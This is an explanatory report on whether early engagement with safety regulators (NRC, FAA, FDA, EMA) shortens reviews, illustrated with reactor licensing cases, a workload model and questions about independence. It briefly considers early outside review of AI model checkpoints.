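# Pre-application engagement: can early regulator access shorten safety reviews of reactors, aircraft, medicines and AI models?

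## How regulators study a product before a formal application

Pre-application engagement is any exchange in which a safety regulator studies a product before its developer formally applies for approval. It ranges from a meeting about a rough design to a signed evaluation of the methods for testing a new reactor fuel. The US regulators of nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines all do it, mostly because staff who already know a product should need less time to judge it once the application arrives. The idea is also attractive for artificial intelligence, where a developer may want to release a model soon after finishing it and outside reviewers may want longer to examine it. Early access might save time, or it might only move the work into a period not counted in the official figures.

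### Licences and applications

A safety licence is a government's permission to build, sell or operate something that the law otherwise prohibits. The developer has to show that the product meets a legal standard, and the regulator examines the evidence and decides whether it does. The regulator can refuse a licence without proof that the product is dangerous.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. Its standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" for workers, the public and the environment (Lutz and White, 2024, *Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101*). The applicant carries the burden of proof in NRC proceedings unless the presiding officer orders otherwise (NRC, *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*).

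The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the designs of aircraft, engines and aviation equipment. It wrote *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* (2017) with three trade associations, AIA, AEA and GAMA. The guide divides the work between the applicant, who shows that the design complies with each rule, and the FAA, which finds that it does. The agency may also accept a trusted applicant's showing without making its own finding.

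The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale based on evidence that they are safe and effective. It also reviews medical devices.

According to Lutz and White, before the NRC formally reviews an application, its staff carry out an acceptance review, a preliminary check that the application contains enough information to examine. They can request missing information or reject the application. If they accept it, they docket it, or enter it in the agency's public record, and the formal review begins. The NRC then publishes a notice of hearing so that members of the public can contest the application, and the staff start the detailed safety and environmental reviews. Much of the remaining process consists of the staff requesting additional information and the applicant answering, so slow answers lengthen the review.

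### Three forms of early engagement

Engagement with the regulator can begin long before a formal application. The NRC's *Review of Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Advanced Reactor Applications* (2024) sets a modest threshold for starting it. The company should have shown enough commercial interest, organisational capacity and design maturity, and should plan to apply. What the company gets from the regulator during this period varies widely, and these differences matter more than the number of meetings.

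The lightest form of pre-application engagement is advice. A company planning a reactor can send the NRC a white paper that sets out a proposed approach and asks for comments. Under the NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports*, the staff reply with observations but make no regulatory findings. The reply is not an official agency position, and the company cannot cite it later as approval. The staff also will not pick the better of two approaches for a company, because that would make the regulator its consultant.

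The FDA has a similar channel for makers of medical devices, the Q-Submission programme. *CDRH Discusses Evolution of Q-Submission Program* (Mulero, 2019) reported that the agency had no plans for a process to appeal this feedback because it is only "our best feedback at the time", as FDA official Joshua Nipper put it. Asked about AI products that might not fall under the FDA's authority, Nipper welcomed early discussion but said a company would be unlikely to get a formal decision from it.

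A regulator's advice does not bind its eventual decision, but it can still help. A developer who learns early that a test programme will not satisfy the staff has time to change it. Advice can also be extensive. Between 1989 and 1994, NRC staff wrote preapplication safety evaluations of three unconventional reactors, two cooled by liquid metal and one by gas, though one evaluation was only a draft. The designs were essentially complete, and the staff reported "no obvious impediments" to licensing them. The NRC's *A Regulatory Review Roadmap For Non-Light Water Reactors* (2017) recounts that the projects ended before any approval. The evaluations therefore never shortened a formal review of those designs.

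A more formal type of early engagement is binding approval of one part of the product. The NRC does this through topical reports, each of which covers one safety topic. The agency reviews and approves these reports separately so that later applications can cite them. If an application meets every limitation and condition in the approval, the staff will not review the subject again, according to the NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports*.

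The NRC roadmap divides the staff's early findings into conditional ones, which accept a feature or method provided that a later test or analysis comes out as expected, and conclusive ones, which have no such proviso. The staff will not reopen either kind as long as any conditions hold and the design has not changed in a way that undermines the finding. But neither kind binds the commissioners who head the agency, and a member of the public may still be able to contest it at a licensing hearing. Only regulations, issued licences and decisions with the Commission's authority count as final agency positions. Conditional findings carry a further risk, since a company can build one proposal on another while both depend on the same unfinished test, and a failed test could undermine them both.

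In aviation, the FAA and the company hold familiarisation meetings before an application and draw up a preliminary certification basis, the set of rules that the aircraft design must meet. This agreement goes further than advice but stops short of approval, since the company must still show that the design meets the rules. The agreement can also change later, and AIA, AEA, GAMA and the FAA warn that changes to the design's scope, the certification basis or the means of showing compliance will alter the certification plan, which the FAA may then have to accept again.

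Finally, a developer can submit finished parts of an application while still working on the rest. The FDA allows this for some medicines and calls it rolling submission. The agency may begin reviewing the parts as they arrive, but it rules only on the whole application, and the deadline for its decision does not start to run until the application is complete. An approved topical report, by contrast, gives the developer a decision to cite in later applications.

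### Formal review time, total time and reviewer effort

People who disagree about whether early engagement makes reviews faster are often measuring different things. Formal review time runs from the regulator's acceptance of the application to its decision. Total time also includes the pre-application period, which starts with the developer's first contact with the regulator. Reviewer effort is the hours that the regulator's staff spend on the product, before and after filing.

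A recent reactor case shows how far apart the first two can be. Long Mott is a proposed plant in Texas where four of X-energy's Xe-100 reactors would supply steam and electricity to a Dow chemical works. The NRC received the application on 31 March 2025 and accepted it for docketing on 12 May. It issued the construction permit on 9 November 2026, according to *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026). Counted from docketing, the formal review took three days less than the 18-month limit that POWER Magazine attributes to Executive Order 14300. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, highlighted the "18-month schedule" in a statement included in World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

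X-energy, however, had been in pre-application engagement with the NRC since 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Texas SMR plant moves to final permitting stage* (2026). The whole process therefore took between just under eight and just under nine years, at least five times as long as the formal review. The permit covers only construction, so the reactors will need a separate operating licence before they can run.

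Attributing all of those years to one plant would be unfair. X-energy's early contact with the NRC concerned its reactor technology, Dow signed its development agreement with X-energy only in 2023, and other buyers of the Xe-100 can use the same groundwork. But the public usually sees the shorter figure. When the NRC (2026) announced the construction permit for the Clinch River reactor of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, it used the phrase "After 14-Month NRC Review" in its headline.

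Total time is also a flawed measure because it starts at first contact. A company that contacts the regulator a year earlier adds a year to its total time, even if the product reaches the market on the same day. A long total time may mean that the regulator was slow, or that the company spent years on engineering and consulted the regulator occasionally. Telling these apart requires knowing what else was happening, especially whether the developer was ever idle while the regulator reviewed its material.

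Reviewer effort is harder to see from outside, though the NRC publishes rough estimates for its pre-application advice. Reviewing a typical white paper takes three to four months and 100 to 150 staff hours, and the agency normally bills the company for the full cost. A developer who submits several white papers may well get a shorter formal review later, but an agency with a fixed number of specialists has to take the hours spent on those papers from its work on other products.

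### A simple model of early and repeated work

Some arithmetic makes the trade-off plainer. The model that follows is an original illustration and comes from none of the three agencies.

Let W be the work that a full review needs, in reviewer-weeks (one person working for one week). Let s be the share of that work that the staff do before filing, and d the share of the early work that they must repeat after filing, because the product has changed or because the early result does not carry over. After filing, the staff face the part they never started, W(1 − s), and the part they must repeat, Wsd:

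Work left after filing = W(1 − s + sd)

Add the early work, Ws, and the sum is:

Total work = W(1 + sd) + overhead

Overhead is the work that early engagement adds beyond what a single late review would need, such as extra meetings and the study of design options that the company later drops.

Suppose a review takes 40 reviewer-weeks. Staff do 60 per cent of the work (s = 0.6), or 24 weeks, before the developer files, and must later repeat a quarter of that early work (d = 0.25). After filing, they have 16 weeks of new work and 6 weeks of repeated work, for a total of 22. Early review cuts the work after filing by 45 per cent but raises the regulator's total work by 15 per cent, to 46 reviewer-weeks excluding overhead, so a developer and a budget officer could disagree about whether early review helped.

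If the staff must repeat everything (d = 1), the early work saves nothing. All 40 weeks remain after filing, and the total is 64 weeks.

| Share done early (s) | Share of early work repeated (d) | Reviewer-weeks left after filing | Total reviewer-weeks, before overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 22 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 28 | 52 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 40 | 64 |

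In general, early review reduces the work after filing by Ws(1 − d) and increases the total by Wsd. When d is above one half, each week saved after filing adds more than a week to the regulator's total work, and overhead adds still more. Reviewing a typical NRC white paper takes between two and a half and four reviewer-weeks, at 40 hours a week. Reviewing four of them would add 10 to 15 weeks to the example if none of that reading replaced later work.

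The value of d therefore matters a great deal, and it depends partly on the form of engagement. It can be close to zero for the subject of an approved topical report, but it is formally close to one for advice, because the staff still have to make every finding after filing, although they will presumably work faster on a design they know. It also depends on how much the product changes. A draft NRC staff paper, *Preapplication Engagement to Optimize Application Reviews*, offered developers who completed a long list of early reviews a schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one, provided the design did not change significantly before the application. The staff warned that substantive changes could invalidate approvals they had already given. The paper had not been through management or legal review, so the offer was only a proposal. Lutz and White, who work for an organisation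 that presses for NRC reform, attach much the same condition to the value of early engagement.

The model holds W fixed, but good early advice might produce a better application that needs less review. It also measures reviewers' work rather than calendar time. Four reviewers could in theory finish 22 reviewer-weeks of work in five and a half calendar weeks, but in practice they and the developer spend time waiting for each other. Early work adds no delay for the developer if staff do it while the engineers are still designing, so the decision can come earlier even when reviewers do more work in total.

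AI development leaves room for that kind of overlap. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a large body of text and other data well, saving copies called checkpoints along the way. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests, adds safeguards such as filters, and releases the result. Outside reviewers could in principle start with the training plan, in which the developer describes the data, computing power, expected abilities and planned safeguards before training begins. They could then test checkpoints as they appear, though each later round of training may change the behaviour they have just tested.

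## Three views of what early review achieves

How early outside reviewers should start work on an AI model depends on what early review achieves. People who know the reactor, aircraft and medicine regulators disagree about that. Some think it saves time and allows deeper scrutiny, some think it mostly moves the work earlier and adds to it, and some worry that it weakens the final check. One person can hold more than one of these views. A vice president of the reactor developer Kairos Power, for example, has told the NRC that early engagement has gone well but has saved the company few months.

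### Early review saves time and deepens scrutiny

One argument for early review is that a regulator and a developer may know little about each other. The NRC wrote most of its reactor rules for plants cooled by ordinary water, and many of the companies now designing other kinds have never applied for a licence. These companies have to learn what evidence the NRC's staff expect, and the staff have to learn how the new reactors work. Christopher Hanson, then the agency's chairman, said at a conference session on the problem that good licensing "begins with successful preapplication interactions" (transcribed in the NRC's *Preapplication Engagement for New and Advanced Reactors*, 2022).

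Tara Neider of TerraPower, another reactor developer, gave the session an example of mismatched expectations from early in her career, when she worked on an application for a cask to store spent nuclear fuel. After her company filed it, the NRC issued a standard review plan, which sets out how staff examine such applications. An NRC manager then complained that the company had not followed the plan's format, and the company had to withdraw and resubmit the application. Neider wanted TerraPower to settle every issue with the staff before they saw its safety analysis.

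Developers can consult the regulator early without losing time because designing a reactor takes years anyway. Robert Taylor worked at the NRC before joining X-energy, the company behind the Long Mott reactors. In *Solving for What's Next*, Taylor (2026) advises companies to "engage early, engage often" while the design is still maturing. X-energy was one of the first companies to use a new method of judging safety by risk, so it submitted a topical report to get the NRC's approval for its use of the method. Taylor says the staff could then concentrate on the results for the reactor during the formal review instead of debating the method. He concedes that the extra early work does not guarantee success.

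Early contact may also produce better evidence, which is the main reason to expect deeper scrutiny. In the *Draft White Paper on Pre-application Engagement*, a letter sent to prospective applicants in July 2021, NRC staff said that engagement would expose gaps in the data and help build a shared understanding of the safety case, the structured argument and evidence that a design is safe enough for its intended use. They singled out test programmes for new safety features because these can take a long time. A company that learns of a missing test after filing must either wait for the result or try to persuade the staff to decide without it.

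The same reasoning applies to medicines, where a company cannot fix a badly designed clinical trial once it is over. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, advises companies on trial design before they apply. When the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU bodies, examined this practice, the agency argued that its advice spares patients from trials of little use and prevents later delays (*Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, 2019).

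Michael Dudek, who ran one of the NRC's licensing branches, gave a more practical reason for early engagement at the 2022 session. If companies announce what they will file and when, the agency can budget for the work and hire or train the right specialists, who may be busy when an application arrives without notice. Dudek also described audits in which the company and the staff run safety calculations before the application and compare results. Disagreements are much easier to deal with then than near a deadline.

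All this rests on a belief that time matters a great deal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that wants new reactors built quickly, gives an example in *Promoting Efficient NRC Advanced Reactor Licensing Reviews to Enable Rapid Decarbonization* (Gilbert, White and Greenwald, 2021). The example imagines successive generations of reactors, each much more numerous than the last. If licensing and building a generation took five years, there would be time for five generations between 2025 and 2050. If it took eight years, there might be time for only three, and the country would have dozens of new reactors instead of hundreds. The growth rate is an assumption, but the example explains why the group cares about a few years' delay to the first plants.

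Some developers would value early engagement even if it saved no time, so a study of review times alone would miss part of its benefit. Kairos vice president Peter Hastings told the NRC session that a predictable outcome probably matters more than a short review. Kairos uses topical reports to deal with its most unusual features first, and approvals reassure investors and customers that the NRC is unlikely to object to those features later.

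### Early review moves work and adds some

However, Hastings also said that each hour the staff spend before an application should in theory save them an hour afterwards, but "that's not been our experience". The NRC had promised to review Kairos's construction permit application in 21 months. Hastings guessed that the review would have taken about 24 months without the company's early work, and said that saving "only a handful of months" might not seem worth four years of engagement at a million dollars a year. Hastings still wanted the NRC to give more credit for early work, not to do less of it.

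Gilbert and colleagues put it more bluntly, writing that "preapplication is a type of review". A company that goes through it is still examined, and pays for the staff's time. They were sceptical of the draft NRC offer of a schedule at least six months shorter. To qualify, a company would have to submit more than ten sets of documents, and the staff would need two years to review many of them. They thought this could cost considerably more than applying without it, and asked for a reduction of nine to twelve months instead. Their comparison somewhat overstates the time needed, since the staff can read several documents at once while the company is still designing, but it is harder to dismiss as a comparison of effort.

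Some of the extra work comes from people forgetting or changing jobs. Companies told Gilbert and colleagues that informal understandings with particular reviewers often did not carry over when the NRC gave the formal application to others. Neider worried that one or two helpful people in a meeting might not speak for "three back in the office" with quite different concerns. She had also often heard that the period before filing is a "honeymoon", and that everything changes once a company submits something in writing.

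The meetings can be unproductive. According to Gilbert and colleagues, the company often does most of the talking and learns little about what the staff think. They prefer how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission works: its staff mark up draft environmental reports for gas terminals with specific comments before the company files. More formal channels can also be slow. Hastings said that the review of one Kairos topical report had grown from one year to more than three, mainly because an NRC office had to move staff around.

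Another objection is that the evidence for early engagement may reflect which developers choose to engage. Those that do may have more money, more experienced staff and more mature designs, and would probably file better applications anyway. The EMA told the European Ombudsman that 15 per cent of developers that complied with its scientific advice failed to win approval, compared with 25 per cent of all developers. The agency says this is because its advice leads to better trials. But a company with a promising medicine and plenty of money may also find it easier to run the trial the agency recommends, so the two percentages cannot show how much of the difference the advice caused.

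Pressure to take part makes the comparison harder still. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) found that engagement with the NRC was officially voluntary but that the agency's statements made it look like "an unwritten rule". When the NRC denied one company's application, it cited limited and ineffective early engagement as part of the reason. If nearly every serious developer takes part, the few that don't will tend to be unusual. For example, a company with too few staff might neglect its early meetings and also write a poor application, without the first causing the second.

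Programme evaluators ran into the same difficulty with medicines. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, studied an FDA pilot that promised early reviews of parts of an application. ASPE's *Independent Evaluation of the FDA's Continuous Marketing Application* (2006) concluded that early review had helped one product, and that the others approved in the first round would probably have succeeded anyway because they met serious medical needs. The pilot took an estimated 190 to 360 extra FDA staff hours per application. Smaller companies liked that it spread out their own work, but that benefit does not reduce the regulator's workload.

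Shorter review times may also owe more to changes in regulators' procedures. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025), another Nuclear Innovation Alliance publication, attributes reductions of up to eight months in recent NRC schedules to running reviews in parallel. Lawyers, managers and an independent panel of safety experts used to conduct their reviews one after another, which at times took up about a third of the schedule. In TerraPower's case, the NRC cut its forecast from 27 months to 19 after the formal review had begun, under pressure from a presidential order. Pre-application engagement may have made the faster schedule easier to meet, but it cannot explain the revision, because the NRC made the original forecast after that engagement had ended.

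Finally, early review may delay other applicants who need the same specialists. GAO calculated that the NRC's staff for licensing new reactors shrank by an average of 16 per cent a year between fiscal years 2016 and 2021. The NRC has since formed core teams, groups of specialists who stay with one design throughout, but a person GAO interviewed doubted there would be enough teams once several applications arrived. ASPE likewise advised the FDA to watch whether early reviews displaced other work. Dudek's point about planning is a partial answer, since advance notice gives an agency time to recruit, but this helps only if the agency has the money and can find the people.

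### Early review can weaken the final check

The European Ombudsman was concerned that the EMA could save months and still make worse decisions. Two experts called coordinators lead the work when a company asks the agency for advice on a trial. If the company later applies to sell the medicine, two experts called rapporteurs lead the evaluation, each with a separate team. A coordinator was allowed to become a rapporteur for the same medicine. The Ombudsman thought it natural that someone who has given specific advice "may be reluctant to take a different view subsequently".

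Academics and civil society groups told the inquiry that an expert may feel bound by earlier advice, or fear for their reputation if they abandon it, even when the evidence has changed. They also said the expert would have to tell a company that it had spent years running a trial on bad advice. But BEUC, a European consumer organisation that responded to the inquiry, accepted in *Shedding Light on EMA Interactions with Companies Before a Medicine Gets Approved* (2019) that companies can get useful guidance from early contact.

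The EMA replied that its advice is not binding and concerns a trial's design, not its results. It also argued that committees take the final decisions, so no single expert controls them, and that some fields have few qualified experts, so excluding any of them could harm public health. Most of the national authorities and companies that responded agreed, and added that using the same experts makes the agency more consistent.

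The European Ombudsman accepted that experts are scarce but was less reassured by the committees, because coordinators and rapporteurs write the draft reports that the committees discuss and can therefore influence a debate without controlling the vote. She recommended keeping the two roles separate as far as possible. At a minimum, one of the two rapporteurs should have had no earlier contact with the company about the medicine. She based this on ordinary human behaviour and public perception, not on examples of medicines that the EMA had wrongly approved. The agency later changed its practice so that experts who advise a company do not evaluate the same drug, according to Pink Sheet's *Major Inquiry Into EMA Pre-Submission Meetings And Bias Risk Concludes*.

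The accusation was harsher in the United States, where Public Citizen (2020), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the FDA that its close collaboration with Biogen over an Alzheimer's drug had "dangerously compromised the independence and objectivity" of senior staff and reviewers. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who left an FDA advisory panel after the drug's approval, told Fortune (2022) that the agency had damaged its credibility and the trust of patients and doctors. A regulator can lose that trust even if its reviewers were impartial.

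Early findings can also go out of date because of design drift, the changes a developer makes between the regulator's early look and the final version. NRC officials told GAO that a new reactor design may perform differently than expected in testing, so the company has to change its application and the staff have to redo work. That is expensive but fairly safe, because everyone knows about the change. It is more dangerous when reviewers do not hear of a change, or hear of it but do not see that it undermines something they accepted earlier.

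An international panel raised this possibility when it reviewed the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls after two crashes. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), chairman Christopher Hart asked whether poor communication had helped a "relatively benign" flight-control function become "much more aggressive" without proper study of the consequences. The panel also argued that examining changes separately can miss their combined effects. This is a problem for any change review, which examines only what has changed since the first review and what those changes affect, because someone has to identify those effects correctly.

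The same review can support the opposite conclusion, that the regulator needed more contact with the developer and needed it to continue as the design changed. AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the team's finding that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of the function and "limited involvement" in assessing it.

The remedy for wasted work conflicts with the remedy for lost independence. A regulator can avoid repeating work by keeping the same people on a product from the first meeting to the decision, as the NRC intends with its core teams, but to protect the final check it should bring in people who have given no advice. These new reviewers need time to learn the product, which increases the share of early work that somebody must repeat (d in the model given earlier). The Ombudsman's minimum of one new lead reviewer out of two is a compromise that keeps some of the saving.

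### Four questions that divide the views

Supporters expect early engagement to shorten formal review. Sceptics expect much of the difference in review times to disappear if one compared equally well-prepared developers under the same procedures. The most convincing test would be a lottery. If more developers wanted early engagement than the staff could handle, the regulator could choose among them at random and later compare formal review times for those chosen and those not. The best substitute is to compare similar products that the same regulator reviewed in the same period, with some independent measure of how ready each developer was.

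**Does total time get shorter?** A shorter formal review doesn't show that total time fell, because the early work may have taken as much time as it saved. Total time also depends partly on when a company first contacts the regulator. A fair comparison would therefore also measure time from a common engineering milestone, such as a finished preliminary design, and count the weeks in which the developer could do nothing but wait for the regulator. If developers with early engagement reached a decision sooner after that milestone, they would have saved time. Counting the regulator's staff hours before and after filing would show whether it had to do more work to achieve this.

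To learn whether early findings survive design changes, somebody would have to follow each finding from the first review to the decision and record whether the staff relied on it, revised it or started again. A high survival rate would be good news for developers, but it would not establish safety, since a finding can survive because nobody checked it. The record would therefore also have to include faults discovered after approval, and whether they were in parts of the product that the regulator had examined early and not re-examined.

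**Does the reviewer stay independent?** One test would be to give the same application to a reviewer who had advised the developer and to one who had not, and compare their objections. This would be more informative than counting approvals, because good advice should also produce more products that deserve approval. The EMA's past files may already contain something close to this test. In about a tenth of its evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had earlier been a coordinator for the same medicine, and each rapporteur wrote a separate assessment. If the former coordinators consistently raised fewer serious objections to the trials than their colleagues did, that would support the Ombudsman's suspicion. Someone would still need to check whether the missing objections were sound, because an expert who knows a trial well may have good reasons for not raising them.

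## Reactor developers and the NRC: did early engagement shorten reviews?

Since 1986, the NRC has invited reactor developers to contact it before they apply. It first did so in a policy statement on advanced reactors, meaning designs that differ from the large water-cooled plants then in service. The three unconventional designs that its staff evaluated between 1989 and 1994 were submitted under that policy. In 2008 the Commission restated the policy and added security to the subjects developers should raise early. It encouraged "the earliest possible interaction" so that developers would learn which requirements applied to them and the public would get an independent assessment of new designs.

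Neither statement gave developers anything in return for engaging with the NRC early. The NRC staff proposed such an exchange in May 2021 in a white paper, *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews*, which builds on the 2008 policy.

### The 2021 offer

The white paper lists what a developer would have to finish before filing to get the six-month reduction in review time. Gilbert and colleagues thought that reduction was too small.

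Most of the work is in topical reports on seven subjects: the basic safety criteria for the design, the method for choosing which accidents the plant must withstand and which equipment matters most to safety, fuel testing, the amount of radioactive material an accident could release, quality assurance, the protection of sensitive security information, and the methods and computer programs for analysing accidents. On other subjects the developer needs only feedback, through meetings, audits or white papers. These include the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and severity of various accidents, and any exemptions the developer wants from the rules. Environmental work is separate, and the staff expected it to start about two years before filing.

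A developer that completed the whole list could also have its application accepted for review in as little as two weeks, because the staff would only need to check administrative matters. If a developer completed only part of the list, the staff might still shorten the schedule, case by case.

Besides keeping the design stable before filing, the developer had to answer the staff's questions on time and avoid substantive changes to the application after filing. The staff said that a breach might affect the schedule, but not that it would cancel the offer. The NRC's undated paper with the warning about invalidated approvals looks like an earlier draft. It was stricter, ruling out any substantive change after filing except those prompted by the staff's questions. The more lenient version is harder for developers to plan around, because nobody can tell beforehand how many months a given change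 will add to the review.

The staff also noted a limit that applies to nearly all the reviews discussed below. A company applying for a construction permit usually has only a preliminary design, so the staff cannot reach conclusive findings on some subjects, either before the application or during the permit review. The permit does not approve the safety of any particular feature unless the company requests that approval. Without a request, the staff decide the question when they review the operating licence application.

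In 2024 NRC staff put their advice on early engagement into Appendix A of final guidance numbered DANU-ISG-2022-01, though the NRC's web page for developers gives the number as 2022-05. By December 2025 the agency was already revising that guidance.

### Engagement plans and readiness assessments

A developer usually begins with a regulatory engagement plan, which sets out what it intends to submit to the NRC and when. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, drafted advice on writing one in its *Industry Guideline for Development of a Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2018). The plan can record what the company and NRC staff have agreed about the type of licence, the order for settling issues and the expected schedule. It is voluntary and is not part of the application. The guideline also suggests pairing company and NRC managers at each level, so that both sides know whom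 to call when a disagreement needs a more senior decision.

Although the plans are voluntary, they now affect a project's status at the NRC. According to the agency's *Pre-Application Activities for Advanced Reactors*, a project counts as active only if the developer has filed a plan or has a substantial history of contact with the NRC. It becomes inactive after a year without activity. This helps the NRC decide where to assign staff, but it also encourages developers to keep up contact just to stay active.

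A readiness assessment comes near the end of the pre-application period. NRC staff read the draft application to find missing information and major problems that nobody has raised yet, and to learn about the design's unusual features. The NRC wanted to schedule these assessments at least six months before filing, which leaves the company some time to fill the gaps. A good result does not guarantee acceptance, because the assessment is separate from the official acceptance review.

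### What the review times measure

The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page last updated in December 2025, compares planned and actual review times for recent projects. The actual times cover only the safety review, which ends when the staff finish their final safety evaluation. The formal review continues until the agency makes its decision.

The next table gives both, along with the pre-application engagement. The NRC had not finished its overall reviews of Clinch River and Long Mott when it updated the page, so their safety review times come from the dates when staff started and completed the safety work.

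| Project | Planned safety review (months) | Actual safety review (months) | Reduction | Formal review (months) | Earlier engagement | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes | 21 | 18 | 14% | about 24 | Contact from about 2018; 11 topical reports submitted by March 2022 | about 5 years |
| NuScale US460 | 24 | 22 | 8% | 22 | Certification of an earlier version of the design | about 17 years, mostly on the earlier version |
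| TerraPower Kemmerer | 27 | 18 | 33% | 21 to 22 | Over 60 meetings, 15 topical reports, 3 technical reports, 6 white papers | over 4 years |
| TVA Clinch River | 17 | about 11 | about 35% | 14 | Site permit; topical reports on the reactor; joint work with Canada's regulator | over 10 years, from the site permit application |
| X-energy Long Mott | 18 | between 17 and 18 | about 2% | 18 | Contact from 2018 | just under 8 to just under 9 years |

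Hermes is a small test reactor, and US460 is a standard design that the NRC approved without reference to a particular site. The other three are commercial power plants. All except US460 received construction permits.

The NRC staff finished Kemmerer's safety review in 18 months instead of the planned 27, a cut of a third, but used only 11 per cent fewer resources than estimated. The percentage column on the NRC's page shows this saving in resources, not the saving in time. The staff seem to have done most of the expected work in less time.

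The NRC says it finished reviewing TerraPower's construction permit application nine months early, counting to the safety evaluation. Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) gives a figure of five months, counting to the permit itself, which the agency issued on 4 March 2026.

The time saved at Clinch River also depends on which schedule is used. The NRC announced that it had decided four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The decision took 14 months, so it was four months early only against the 18-month limit in Executive Order 14300. Against the NRC's published 17-month plan, it would be three months early, but that plan covered only the safety evaluation, which the staff finished in about 11 months. Comparing the evaluation with its own plan, as the NRC does for its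 other projects, would have shown a saving of about six months.

These reductions don't measure the benefit of early engagement, because the NRC sets the planned time after the pre-application period ends. If the staff expect their early work to save six months, they have already taken six months off the plan. A review that finishes on time may therefore have gained more from early engagement than one that finishes far ahead of its plan.

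Measuring the time saved requires an estimate of how long the review would have taken without the early work, and a rough one exists for Hermes. Peter Hastings guessed 24 months when the NRC was promising 21. The safety review took 18, so by that guess four years of engagement saved the company six months, rather than the three Hastings had suggested. But the guess was offhand and came from someone who had argued for larger savings.

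### Where Kemmerer's nine months came from

TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming is the best case to study, because the company did extensive work with the NRC before filing and the schedule moved several times. The American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC* reports that George Wilson, who runs TerraPower's regulatory affairs, listed the meetings and documents at an NRC meeting. The company had also trained NRC staff on its design and gone through a readiness assessment. "The more they knew, the faster the reviews went," Wilson said.

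The NRC accepted TerraPower's application in May 2024 and planned to finish its review in August 2026. In February 2025 it told the company it had completed the draft safety evaluation a month early, and it moved the target to June 2026. President Trump did not sign Executive Order 14300 until 23 May 2025, so the order cannot account for the first two months saved.

On 1 July 2025 the agency moved the target again, to the end of December. It credited both the order and "frequent and productive engagements" with TerraPower, according to Nuclear News' *More good news for TerraPower on Kemmerer construction permit* (2025). But it said most of the time savings would come from streamlining reviews by management and by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent panel of safety experts. The staff finished about a month before the new target.

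The nine months saved therefore consist of two before the order, six in the July revision and one at the end. Finan calculated that the time to complete the final safety evaluation fell from nine months to four when the NRC began to run the last reviews in parallel. That explains five of the months saved, and the other four or so might reflect how well the staff knew the design. Good communication during the formal review may explain some of those four, and a developer could have had that without any pre-application engagement.

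Those meetings also left questions open when the NRC set its December target, including questions about the qualification of materials, the earthquake design of some structures and the documents behind the risk assessment. One question was how TerraPower should treat preventive controls under the Licensing Modernization Project, the risk-based method that X-energy also used and that the NRC had endorsed in 2020. The Kemmerer review suggests that the staff can accept a method early and still disagree with the company about how to apply it.

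### Other reasons for faster reviews

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already told the NRC to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The executive order went further, setting maximum review times of 12 or 18 months and asking for shorter ones where possible. Kock and Bowman (2025), two senior NRC managers, reported in *NRC Licensing Efficiency Initiatives Update* that the agency's standard schedules had fallen by about 47 per cent on average. A cut of that size would shorten a 34-month schedule to 18 months. Managers also told staff to aim for estimates at least 15 per cent below the time and effort of similar past reviews.

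The tight 18-month limit makes review time a poor measure of early engagement. X-energy spent about seven years in contact with the NRC before the Long Mott application, longer than Kairos or TerraPower did before theirs, and the NRC issued its decision almost exactly at the limit. Without those seven years, the staff might have needed much longer, or they might still have met the limit by adding people or leaving more work for the operating licence review. Clay Sell, X-energy's chief executive, told World Nuclear News that the permit came earlier than expected and gave part of the credit to reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years.

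Kock and Bowman found that the NRC's routine work also sped up between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary changes to the licences of operating reactors became about 15 per cent faster and took 18 per cent fewer staff hours. These are small jobs on familiar plants, without years of pre-application engagement, so they give a rough idea of how much faster the agency was getting in general. Any estimate of how much early engagement shortened reviews of new reactors should subtract a similar amount. Part of the general speed-up came before the executive order. The NRC shortened reviews by 18 per cent in the first year after it replaced a standard one-year target with estimates based on past performance.

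The time between the safety evaluation and the permit has also shrunk, though this has little to do with a developer's early meetings with reactor specialists. US law requires a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, even when nobody contests it. For Hermes, this stage lasted about six months, and the hearing took roughly four of them. In July 2024 the Commission decided to rely mostly on written material. Finan records that the hearing for Hermes 2, the company's next reactor, then took ten weeks. The permit followed the safety evaluation by about three months at Kemmerer and Clinch River, and by ten days at Long Mott.

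The type of application has also changed. Finan compares Kemmerer's original 27-month schedule with the 46 months the NRC needed for its initial review of the Westinghouse AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Westinghouse wanted certification of a standard design, whereas TerraPower wanted permission to build one plant from a preliminary design. The first review of a preliminary design is shorter partly because the company has postponed some of the questions.

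Reviews may have become shorter simply because the NRC had more people available. Its licensing staff shrank until 2021, and Michael Dudek told the NRC conference in 2022 that hiring and training a new generation was a priority. Staff have also begun using AI tools to look up precedents and compare documents. None of these sources quantifies how much either change contributed.

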